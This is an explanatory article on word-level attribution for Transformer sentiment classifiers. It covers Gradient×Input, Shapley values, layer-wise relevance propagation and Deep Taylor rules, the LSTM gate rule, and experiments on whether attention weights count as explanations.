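# Deep Taylor Relevance Explanations for Transformer Sentiment Classifiers

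## What does it mean to explain a sentiment prediction word by word?

Sentiment classification sorts texts by the opinion they express, usually into positive and negative. Film reviews are the standard texts for this task. Most current classifiers are Transformers, neural networks whose central operation, attention, combines information from different words in a text. A Transformer can label a review correctly without showing the user which words led to the label.

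Deep Taylor decomposition is one way to explain a sentiment prediction word by word. It divides the score that the network computes among the words of the review. Researchers developed the method for networks simpler than Transformers, and it has been difficult to adapt, both because of what a Transformer computes and because it is unclear what a word's "share" of a score means.

### The reviews

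Researchers often test explanations of sentiment predictions on three collections of English film reviews. SST-2 comes from the treebank in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013), for which three people judged each of 215,154 phrases from 11,855 review sentences. *GLUE*, a benchmark of language tasks (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), kept only the sentence-level labels and two classes, positive and negative. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, usually called IMDB, has 25,000 strongly polar reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. The Movie Reviews set in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), has only 2,000 reviews, averaging 774 tokens, but people have also marked the passages that support each label.

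### One review inside a Transformer

A classifier built on BERT, the Transformer that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018), splits the review "not a great film" into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. If each of the four words is one token, there are six tokens in total, because BERT adds a special classification token at the front and a separator at the end. Each token then becomes a vector of 768 numbers (in the smaller of BERT's two standard sizes). This vector is the sum of three learned embeddings: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for which text it belongs to when the input has two. The rest of the network works on the resulting table of six rows and 768 columns.

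Twelve layers rework this table, all with the same structure but with different weights. Each begins with attention, in the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues gave it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The network multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well the two match. A softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights summing to 1, converts the matches into attention weights, and the token's new representation is the weighted sum of all the values:

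$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the stacked queries, keys and values of the six tokens, and $d_k$ is the dimension of a key. For a single token $j$, the formula becomes $y_j=\sum_i p_{ij}v_i$, where $p_{ij}$ is the attention weight of token $i$ for token $j$.

Because of the softmax, a token's attention weight depends on the other tokens' matches as well as its own. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the query of "great" has a scaled match of 1 with the first and 0 with the second. The weights are then 0.73 and 0.27. If the first match rises to 2, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12, so the second token loses more than half its weight even though its own match is still 0.

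BERT runs twelve of these attention heads side by side in each layer, joins their outputs and passes them through one more matrix. It then adds the result to the vector that went in (the residual connection) and applies layer normalisation:

$$y_i=\frac{x_i-\mathbb{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}}$$

In this formula, $x_i$ is one of the 768 numbers in a token's vector, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The model then multiplies the result by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. Because the mean and variance are taken over all 768 numbers, each output number depends on every input number.

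The second half of the layer is a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In the original Transformer it computes $\max(0,xW_1+b_1)W_2+b_2$, which is a linear layer, a rectifier that sets negative values to zero, and another linear layer. Many later models use a smoother function called GELU, which lets some negative values through. Because of this difference, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, had to alter the Deep Taylor rules. The layer ends with another residual connection and another normalisation.

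After the twelfth layer, the classifier uses only the row of the classification token, which by then includes information from all four words through attention. It takes the dot product of this row with one learned weight vector per class to get the logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. Explanations usually start from the logit rather than the probability. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on such scores, justifies this by noting that a sigmoid, the function that turns a single logit into a probability, outputs 0.5 for an input of zero, so the probability includes an amount that no word contributed.

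Generative models such as LLaMA, Meta's family of open-weight language models, must be adapted for classification because they are trained to predict the next token and have no classification token. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token attends to the whole text. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, compared two methods. The first attaches a linear head to the last token's final vector $s$, giving logits $z=Ws+b$. The second places the text in a prompt and trains the model to answer with the name of the class, so the score to explain is the logit of a word in the vocabulary. On patent texts, the linear head matched or exceeded BERT-type classifiers when each text had one label, and the two methods did not differ by a statistically significant margin in the main comparison.

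For sentiment, the evidence favours a trained readout over plain prompting. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) trained a small classifier on the internal vectors of a frozen three-billion-parameter Llama model and did far better than by prompting the same model. It is less clear whether the classifier should read from the last token. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025), which used IMDB and SST-2 among other sets, warns that the last token may miss sentiment expressed earlier in the text. Yousefiramandi and Cooney found that averaging over all tokens changed their scores by at most 0.01, but they worked with patents, not reviews. A single linear layer is also useful for explanation, because each class corresponds to one vector that a researcher can examine directly, as *From Generative to Discriminative* (2026) points out in work on emotion in speech.

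### Shares of a score

An attribution method takes an input $x=(x_1,\dots,x_N)$ and one output $f(x)$, such as the logit for "positive", and assigns each $x_i$ a number $R_i$, its contribution to that output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give this definition in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* and note that the literature also calls these numbers relevance. A Transformer's numerical inputs are the coordinates of its embeddings, so a token's relevance is the sum of the relevances of its 768 coordinates.

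The words' relevance scores should add up to the model's output, $\sum_i R_i=f(x)$. This requirement is called conservation, and *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) lists completeness and efficiency as other names for it. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the family of methods that includes Deep Taylor decomposition, imposes it at every layer, so each layer must pass on all the relevance it receives from the layer above. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) describes relevance as "neither created nor destroyed" on the way from output to input. Layers also contain biases, which are constants that belong to no word, and that paper leaves them out of the propagation.

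The simplest attribution method is Gradient×Input, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it:

$$R_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the derivative by the input shows how much each input contributes to the output. The derivative alone shows only how much the output would change if that input increased slightly. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with two investments that grow into a total capital of $1.05x_1+10x_2$. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar returns more in the second investment. But if the investor had put in $100,000 and $1,000, the first investment accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for only $10,000.

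A very simple classifier has one weight per word. To score the review "not a great film", it adds the weights of those four words and labels the review positive if the sum is above zero.

| Word | Weight | Relevance | Score without the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1.2 | −1.2 | 2.1 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| great | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.1 |
| film | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The score is −1.2 + 0 + 2.0 + 0.1 = 0.9. Each word's input value is 1 (the word is present), so Gradient×Input returns each word's weight as its relevance, and the relevances sum to the score. This division is hard to dispute because removing one or more words changes the score by exactly the sum of their relevances. For example, removing "not" and "great" lowers the score to 0.1, a drop of 0.8, which equals −1.2 + 2.0.

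The classifier is also wrong, since 0.9 means positive, and an exact explanation of its prediction doesn't change that. Socher and colleagues observed in 2013 that models that ignore word order can do well on long documents, where a few strong words determine the sentiment, but cannot handle hard cases of negation.

### When words interact

Change the classifier so that "not" does nothing on its own and only weakens "great":

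$$f(x)=2.0\,x_{\text{great}}+0.1\,x_{\text{film}}-1.2\,x_{\text{not}}\,x_{\text{great}}$$

The full review still scores 0.9, but the −1.2 now applies only when both words are present, and nothing in the function assigns it to either word alone. Here are three ways to divide it, all of which give "a" zero.

| Method | not | great | film | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | −1.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
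| Shapley value | −0.6 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| All of the interaction to "not" | −1.2 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Gradient×Input assigns the full −1.2 to each word, which breaks conservation. Removing one word at a time produces the same row for the same reason. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) explains this error using a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its derivatives at a point. Gradient×Input keeps the first-order terms and drops the terms that multiply inputs together. Here the dropped term accounts for the full gap of 1.2 between −0.3 and 0.9.

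The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages a word's effect over the possible combinations of other words, and so splits the interaction equally. Both it and the last row, which assigns the whole interaction to "not", satisfy conservation. But the last row's numbers are the same as those of the purely additive classifier, so a reader who saw only the word scores could not tell which classifier had produced the label, even though the two behave differently. When "great" is deleted, one scores −1.1 and the other 0.1.

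*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) proves that fourteen methods, including Deep Taylor, all compute weighted sums of the effects an input has alone and the effects it has jointly with others. The methods differ in the weights. The paper's example is a network that recognises a study room by the function $3x_{\text{book}}+2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$. With all three objects present, the book's Shapley value is 3⅔, but its attribution is 5 if measured by how much the output falls when the book is removed.

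Deng and colleagues propose three tests of a fair division. Each input should receive all of its independent effect, a joint effect should go only to the inputs that take part in it, and the whole joint effect should be divided among them. Gradient×Input fails at least one of these tests here, while the methods in the other two rows pass all three. Singling out the Shapley value requires a further condition, symmetry, which gives equal shares to inputs with interchangeable roles. "Not" and "great" have mathematically interchangeable roles in the product, but no theorem establishes whether a linguist would call the resulting −0.6 the contribution of "not".

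Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the five methods they studied, which include Gradient×Input and removing single inputs, can fix this. The methods agree with one another and correctly predict the effect of every possible removal only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, because one number per input can't describe what inputs do together. They also found that all the methods gave the same results on a very shallow network trained on IMDB, which behaved nearly linearly because each word contributed more or less independently of its context.

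In a Transformer, the effect of one word can depend on the others. The attention output is a sum of products $p_{ij}v_i$, where the weight $p_{ij}$ depends on other tokens as well as on token $i$, and layer normalisation divides by a quantity computed from the whole vector. The word "not" may change the value that "great" passes on, the weight "great" receives, or both. Any method that reports one score per word needs a way to divide such effects among the words, and in Deep Taylor decomposition the choice of propagation rules determines that division.

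### Faithful or merely convincing

When several divisions add up to the model's score, a user needs a way to choose between them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for separating two standards: an explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model arrived at its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. A person asked for the most telling word in "not a great film" would probably choose "not", but the additive classifier called the review positive, mainly because of "great". A heat map that highlighted "not" most strongly would therefore be plausible but unfaithful.

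Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation of it. They also argue that people should not be asked to grade faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues measure the two separately. For plausibility, they compare an explanation with the passages that people marked. People differ somewhat in what they mark. On 96 of the film reviews, annotators' agreement with the majority choice was 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For faithfulness, they delete the words the explanation highlights and record how far the predicted probability falls.

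Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, since a method might be good enough for film reviews but useless for question answering. Word scores depend on what they call the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and each part contributes independently of the rest. This assumption holds by construction for the additive classifier but has to be tested for a Transformer.

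## How does Deep Taylor decomposition share out a prediction?

The propagation rules are older than the Taylor theory that justifies them. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to show which pixels had led an image classifier to its answer. The calculation begins at the output neuron, whose relevance is the score itself. It divides this relevance among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each of their totals among the neurons below them, and continues until it reaches the input. If $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ is the portion that passes from neuron $j$ down to neuron $i$, then

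$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j}=R_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

These equations apply conservation to every single neuron, but they leave the size of each portion open.

Bach and colleagues therefore describe LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms could satisfy, and warn that some of these give misleading results. In their counterexample, each input of a linear classifier receives relevance in proportion to the absolute size of its contribution. For the additive classifier that scored "not a great film" at 0.9, this rule would give "not" 0.33, "great" 0.55 and "film" 0.03. The total is still 0.9, but "not" now appears as evidence for a positive review.

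Their own basic rule keeps the signs. During prediction, neuron $i$ adds $x_iw_{ij}$ (its activation times a weight) to the sum that neuron $j$ computes, and the rule divides $j$'s relevance in the same proportions:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

For the additive classifier, this rule gives the same shares as Gradient×Input. The rule is sensible, but the 2015 paper doesn't prove that it is the right one. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015; journal version 2017), Montavon, Bach and colleagues called the choice of rules mainly heuristic and set out to derive them from a Taylor expansion.

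### Root points

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference input $\tilde x$ by its value and slopes there:

$$f(x)=f(\tilde x)+\sum_i\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\tilde x}(x_i-\tilde x_i)+r$$

The remainder $r$ contains all the higher-order terms. If the reference input is a root point, meaning $f(\tilde x)=0$, the first term disappears and each term in the sum can serve as the relevance of one input. An input receives a large share if it differs a lot from the reference and the output is sensitive to that difference.

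Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that detects buildings. A suitable root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred. The sky and trees are identical in both pictures, so they receive no relevance. In general, a good root point lacks whatever the classifier detected but otherwise differs as little as possible from the original input.

The explainer has to choose the root point, and this choice affects the shares even when the function is linear and the expansion is exact. For the additive classifier, one root is the empty review, where every word has the value 0, and it gives the familiar shares of −1.2, 0, 2.0 and 0.1. Another root keeps "not", "a" and "film" and reduces "great" from 1 to 0.55, which also brings the score to zero. Only "great" differs from this reference, so it receives the full 0.9 and "not" receives nothing. This point is still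 a root, although no review contains 55% of a word, and both sets of shares satisfy conservation.

### Why one expansion of the whole network fails

Finding a good root point in a deep network is hard. Finding the nearest root means solving an optimisation problem in which every step requires running the network, and because the problem may not be convex, the search may fail. Bach and colleagues add that even a successful search can be useless, because a change too small for a person to see is sometimes enough to bring an image classifier's score to zero, and the difference between the image and such a root explains nothing. They also considered searching along a straight line towards the closest example of another class, but most points on that line look unlike any real image. Text has a similar problem, since most points between two word embeddings don't correspond to any word.

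A first-order expansion also drops the terms in the remainder that involve several inputs at once, the same problem that broke conservation for Gradient×Input.

Montavon and colleagues measured this loss on pairs of handwritten digits. They trained networks to output 100 if the image contained a digit from 0 to 3 and 0 if it did not. The other digit, from 4 to 9, was a distraction. Expanding the whole network around its nearest root lost a large fraction of the relevance, and the heat maps became noisy and incomplete when the network had two nonlinear layers instead of one.

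Deep Taylor decomposition replaces the single expansion with one for each neuron. It treats the relevance $R_j$ of a neuron as a function of the activations in the layer below, finds a root of that function, and passes each first-order term down to the corresponding neuron as its share of the relevance. It then repeats this step for the neurons that received these shares. Roots are much easier to find for a single neuron because it computes only a weighted sum and a rectifier. This procedure conserved the score on the digit pairs.

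### From root points to rules

Take a neuron with activation $h_j=\max(0,\sum_i x_iw_{ij}+b_j)$, where the bias $b_j$ is zero or negative, and suppose that its relevance equals its activation. To find a root, start from the actual input $x$ and move along some direction $v$ until the sum inside the rectifier reaches zero. The distance from that point to the input is

$$x_i-\tilde x_i=\frac{v_i}{\sum_{i'}v_{i'}w_{i'j}}\,h_j$$

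Multiplying by the slope of the active neuron, $w_{ij}$, gives the portion of relevance for input $i$:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{v_iw_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}v_{i'}w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

These portions always add up to $R_j$, so every direction of search yields a rule that satisfies conservation.

Suppose the direction is the input itself, $v_i=x_i$. All inputs then shrink together towards zero, and if the bias is zero the root is the origin. The result is exactly the basic rule of Bach and colleagues, now with a root point behind it. They had noticed that this rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron with relevance 1 has contributions of 5 and −4.9, they sum to 0.1 and the portions are 50 and −49. The epsilon rule therefore adds a small constant to the denominator:

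$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{z_j+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j,\qquad z_j=\sum_i x_iw_{ij}+b_j$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$, the portions in this example fall to 25 and −24.5. They sum to 0.5, so the constant has absorbed half of the relevance. The epsilon rule improves stability but loses some conservation. Researchers usually keep $\epsilon$ small to limit this loss, though biases also absorb relevance.

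The z-plus rule comes from a different direction. Only the inputs with positive weights shrink, and those with negative weights keep their actual values:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}w_{i'j}^+}\,R_j$$

Here $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The rule requires inputs that are zero or positive, as they are after a rectifier. Montavon and colleagues proved that, under this condition, the relevances sum to the score and none is negative.

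### A network with two inputs

A small network shows how much the root point affects the result. It has inputs $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, two hidden neurons and no biases:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)=3,\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,2x_1-x_2)=3$$

The output is $h_1+h_2=6$. The output neuron only adds the hidden activations, which cannot be negative, so its only root is $h_1=h_2=0$. Each hidden neuron therefore receives a relevance of 3.

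Under the epsilon rule, with $\epsilon$ close to 0, each hidden unit divides its relevance according to the inputs' contributions. $h_1$ divides its relevance of 3 into 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, and $h_2$ gives 4 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$. The totals are 6 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Gradient×Input gives the same totals, because the derivatives of the output are 3 and 0 and each is multiplied by its input.

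The z-plus rule treats $h_1$ the same way, since both of its weights are positive. For $h_2$, it holds $x_2$ at 1 and lowers $x_1$ until $2x_1-x_2$ is zero, which happens at $x_1=0.5$. Only $x_1$ changes, so it receives all 3 units of relevance from $h_2$. The totals are 5 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$.

Word embeddings can contain negative numbers, so the z-plus rule does not suit the lowest layer of a text classifier. For unrestricted inputs, Montavon and colleagues derived the w² rule, which uses the root nearest to the input and divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

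| Rule | Root for $h_1$ | Root for $h_2$ | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon (near 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 6 | 0 |
| z-plus | (0, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 5 | 1 |
| w² | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.8, 1.6) | 3.9 | 2.1 |

Every row sums to 6, so conservation gives no reason to prefer one over another. Removing $x_2$ leaves the output at 6, which supports the epsilon rule's zero. But if $x_1$ is already absent, adding $x_2$ raises the output from 0 to 1. Averaging these two effects gives $x_2$ a Shapley value of 0.5 and leaves 5.5 for $x_1$, halfway between the epsilon and z-plus results. Later work proved that the Taylor theory does not sufficiently constrain the choice of root point.

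The rules differ mainly in how they handle evidence against a prediction. Input $x_2$ raises $h_1$ by 1 and lowers $h_2$ by 1. The epsilon rule adds the two effects and gives $x_2$ a relevance of 0, the same as an input with no connections. The z-plus rule ignores the negative effect. Montavon and colleagues wanted non-negative relevance because they assumed that no pixel counts against the presence of an object. That assumption seems wrong for sentiment, since a review can praise the acting and condemn the plot. Text research has mostly used the epsilon rule. *What is relevant in a text document?* (2017) applied LRP to document classifiers and took the sign of a word's relevance to show whether the word counted for or against a class.

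With more layers, the derivation needs an additional assumption. A hidden neuron's relevance equals its activation in the small network, but in a deeper one it also depends on everything the network computes above that neuron. Montavon and colleagues write the relevance as the activation multiplied by a factor from the upper layers. They treat this factor as a constant during the expansion because it should change only slightly with the activations below. This let them apply the rules to large image networks without retraining. They had no rule for the normalisation layers in those networks and bypassed them when passing relevance back.

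### Gates in recurrent networks

All of these rules divide weighted sums. They do not cover a product of two quantities that both depend on the input. Such products are everywhere in long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), recurrent networks that were standard for text before Transformers. An LSTM processes a sentence one word at a time and updates a set of memory cells:

$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,z_t$$

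The network computes the new content $z_t$, the forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ from the current word and its own previous output. The gates are numbers between 0 and 1, where $f_t$ determines how much old content stays and $i_t$ determines how much new content enters. Each product of a gate and the content it scales is therefore an interaction, like the product of "not" and "great" in the previous section, and can be divided in several ways.

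Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed giving all of the product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate:

$$R_{\text{gate}}=0,\qquad R_{\text{signal}}=R_{\text{product}}$$

They argued that the gate has already had its effect during prediction, when it determined the size of the product. Suppose a memory cell with relevance 2 adds two products of a gate and a signal, 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The epsilon rule assigns 1.8 to one product and 0.2 to the other. Each signal then receives all of its product's relevance, and the gate receives none. Both signals have the value 2, but one gets nine times the relevance of the other because its gate was more open.

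Arras and colleagues tested the rule on a bidirectional LSTM, which processes each sentence both forwards and backwards. Other researchers had trained it on the Stanford treebank of film reviews to choose among five classes, from very negative to very positive. It classified 46.3% of the test sentences correctly, or 82.9% when it only had to separate positive from negative. Arras and colleagues took the 1,849 sentences with at least ten words and deleted up to five words from each by setting their embeddings to zero. If the network had classified a sentence correctly, they first deleted the words with the highest relevance for the true class, which should make accuracy fall. If it had been wrong, they first deleted the words with the lowest relevance, since these should have counted against the right answer.

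LRP produced the largest change in both directions. The comparison method, which scores words by squared derivatives, did worse than random deletion on the misclassified sentences. A squared derivative can't be negative, so its lowest scores identify words that hardly matter, not words that are evidence against a class. Across the test set, the words LRP scored as most relevant to "very positive" included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", but also "wall". The top words by squared derivatives for the same class included "broken-down" and "lackadaisical".

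One variant of LRP conserved the total relevance exactly by returning the relevance absorbed by biases and by the stabilising constant. It did slightly worse than the standard version, so exact conservation does not guarantee a better ranking of words.

### Deriving and testing the gate rule

As with the original rules, the Taylor derivation came after the rule was already in use. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, modelled the relevance of a product as

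$$R(z_g,z_s)=\mathrm{sigm}(z_g)\cdot\tanh(z_s)\cdot c$$

where $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the inputs to the gate and the signal, and $c$ is a constant. A sigmoid is never exactly zero, so the function is zero only when $z_s=0$. The nearest root therefore leaves the gate unchanged and sets the signal to zero. Since the gate does not differ from its reference value, its first-order term is zero and the signal takes the rest.

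The derivation isn't exact for a standard LSTM, because the hyperbolic tangent flattens out. At $z_s=1$, the function contains $\tanh(1)=0.76$, while its first-order term contains 1, about 31% too much. The two agree exactly if the signal uses a rectifier or no nonlinearity. The result also depends on the signal being able to reach zero. Arras and colleagues note that if the signal were also a sigmoid, the expansion would suggest a different division.

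Other researchers had meanwhile proposed dividing the relevance between gate and signal, either equally or in proportion to their values. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) compared these rules with giving all the relevance to the signal, first on an arithmetic task where the correct answer is known. The researchers trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single memory cell, to pick two numbers out of a sequence and subtract the second from the first. In a good explanation, the first number's relevance should rise as its value rises, and the second's should fall as its value rises. Giving all the relevance to the signal produced correlations between relevance and value of 0.985 for the first number and −0.993 for the second. An equal split gave 0.08 and −0.29, and the proportional rule 0.03 and −0.08. Replacing one number at a time with zero, which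 seems a more direct test, gave 0.99 for the first number but only −0.69 for the second. Arras and colleagues suggest that the networks behaved erratically because they had never been trained on a sequence with one of its two numbers missing.

They then repeated the deletion test on film reviews with the same sentiment network, removing up to three words per sentence. In the next table, 0 is the result of random deletion, and 100 is the result of ranking words by how much the predicted probability changes when each word's embedding is set to zero.

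| Method | Highest relevance removed first | Lowest relevance removed first |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal takes all | 97 | 49 |
| LRP, proportional split | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, split by absolute value | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, equal split | −3 | 3 |
| Gradient×Input | 66 | 31 |
| Change in logit with one word set to zero | 96 | 50 |

The equal split, which the Shapley value would assign to a single product, did no better than chance. Splitting relevance fairly at each multiplication evidently does not produce useful word scores for a whole network. The proportional rule can be unstable because it divides by the sum of gate and signal, which can be close to zero. In related experiments, Arras and colleagues had to raise its stabilising constant from 0.001 to 0.2.

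The table also shows that LRP and Gradient×Input differ here, although they agreed on the two-input network. Arras and colleagues state that equality requires $\epsilon$ to be zero and the network to contain no nonlinearities other than rectifiers and max pooling. In an LSTM, Gradient×Input also follows the derivative through the gates, while LRP's gate rule blocks that path.

These results strongly favour the gate rule over its rivals, but they come from one sentiment network of modest accuracy. The test also favours methods that resemble it, since both the evaluation and the 100 mark depend on removing words. LRP came close to that mark when supporting words were removed first, and it needs only one forward and one backward pass, whereas setting words to zero takes a separate run for each word. Arras and colleagues also cite some support from another task. In *Evaluating neural network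 explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018), LRP with the same gate rule was one of the two best methods at identifying the subject that determines a verb's form.

The word scores also reflected negation. For 213 two-word phrases such as "not good" that the network classed as negative, the negating word had an average relevance of 2.5 for that class and the positive word −1.4. In the 2017 heat maps for "very negative", "not" and "n't" had positive relevance before words like "funny" and negative relevance before words like "horrible". No additive classifier could give the same word a different sign in different sentences. The network misclassified "it never fails to engage us", and its heat map showed strong relevance for "fails" and almost none for "never". Yet the network classified "never engages us" as negative. Arras and colleagues suggest that the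 strong sentiment of "fails" overshadowed the negation.

### Why a gate resembles an attention weight

In a Transformer's attention sum, $y_j=\sum_i p_{ij}v_i$, the value vector $v_i$ acts as the signal and the attention weight $p_{ij}$ as the gate. The Taylor argument appears to carry over, because a softmax output, like a sigmoid, is never exactly zero, so the product can be zero only if the value is. Researchers later applied the gate rule to attention for this reason, giving all the relevance to the values.

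Each LSTM gate is a separate sigmoid, so one can open without closing another, whereas raising one attention weight lowers the others. An LSTM also has a separate gate for every memory cell, while one attention weight scales an entire value vector.

The gate rule is more questionable for a word that acts mainly through the gate. If "not" only reduces the weight on "great", the rule gives it no relevance. Arras and colleagues designed their arithmetic experiments to avoid this case. The original task has separate markers that indicate which numbers to use, and they removed these markers because it was unclear how much relevance a marker should receive. Negation did receive relevance in the LSTM, so "not" must have affected the signals there as well as any gates. Whether it does so in a Transformer depends on how much the model handles context through its attention weights.

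## Can attention weights serve as the explanation?

A Transformer already computes attention weights, which look like an explanation because they divide a total of 1 among the tokens of a text. In a BERT classifier, the obvious weights to display are those of the classification token in the last layer. Showing them as a heat map requires no root points or propagation rules.

These weights are only one part of the calculation. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analysed a sentiment classifier simple enough to write out in full, with a single attention layer and no feed-forward block or residual connection. With one attention head, its score is

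$$f(x)=\sum_i p_i\,w^\top v_i$$

where $p_i$ is the classification token's attention weight for token $i$, $v_i$ is that token's value vector, and $w$ holds the output weights. Leaving out the special tokens, such a classifier could score "not a great film" like this:

| Word | Attention weight $p_i$ | Value's effect $w^\top v_i$ | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.3 | −4 | −1.2 |
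| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| great | 0.4 | 5 | 2.0 |
| film | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The score is 0.9. A heat map of the attention weights would show "a" twice as strongly as "film", although "a" contributes nothing. It would show "not" and "great" in the same colour, although they push the score in opposite directions. It would also look the same for either class, because if the output weights for "negative" are those for "positive" with the signs flipped, every contribution changes sign but the attention weights do not change. BERT has the same problem because its class vectors are used only after the last attention layer.

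Lopardo and colleagues also derived the gradient of the score with respect to a token's embedding $e_i$. For one head it is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}=p_i\,W_v^\top w+\frac{p_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}\left(w^\top v_i-f\right)W_k^\top q$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys, and $q$ is the classification token's query. The first term is the word's effect through its value, and the second is its effect through its attention weight. Extra attention to "great" raises the score because 5 is more than 0.9, while extra attention to "a" lowers it. Since $p_i$ multiplies both terms, attention weights and gradients correlate to some extent in this model, but the signs come from the other factors.

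In one review that Lopardo and colleagues tested, every method picked out "questionable" as important, but only Gradient×Input and LIME marked it as negative. (LIME fits a linear model to the predictions for copies of the text with words removed.) Only the attention weights ranked "popular" first.

In a full Transformer, the attention weights also leave out the residual connections and the feed-forward blocks.

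### The debate over recurrent classifiers

The best-known experiments on this question used recurrent networks. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained bidirectional LSTMs on several tasks, including two-class versions of the Stanford treebank and IMDB. The LSTM produces a hidden state for each word, an attention layer weights these states, and an output layer classifies their weighted sum. F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.81 on the treebank and 0.88 on IMDB.

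Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, words with high attention weights should also matter by other measures. They compared the weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which record how much the output changes when one word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Compared with attention weights | Treebank | IMDB |
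|---|---|---|
| Gradients, LSTM | 0.38–0.40 | 0.37 |
| Leave-one-out scores, LSTM | 0.33–0.34 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Gradients, network without recurrence | 0.69 | 0.65–0.66 |

Without ties, a τ of 0.4 means that two rankings order 70% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the arbitrary ordering of unimportant words may lower τ. But gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention.

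The last row suggests a reason. In the network without recurrence, each hidden state depends on only one word. In an LSTM, the hidden state at "great" also contains information about the words around it, so a weight on that state is not a weight on that word alone. A Transformer has the same problem from its second layer onwards.

The second experiment changed only the attention weights. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative IMDB review, the original weights emphasised "waste", and shuffling them moved the prediction by a median of only 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. For the same review, these weights emphasised "was" instead. They measured the difference using Jensen–Shannon divergence,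 which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the divergence was close to the maximum.

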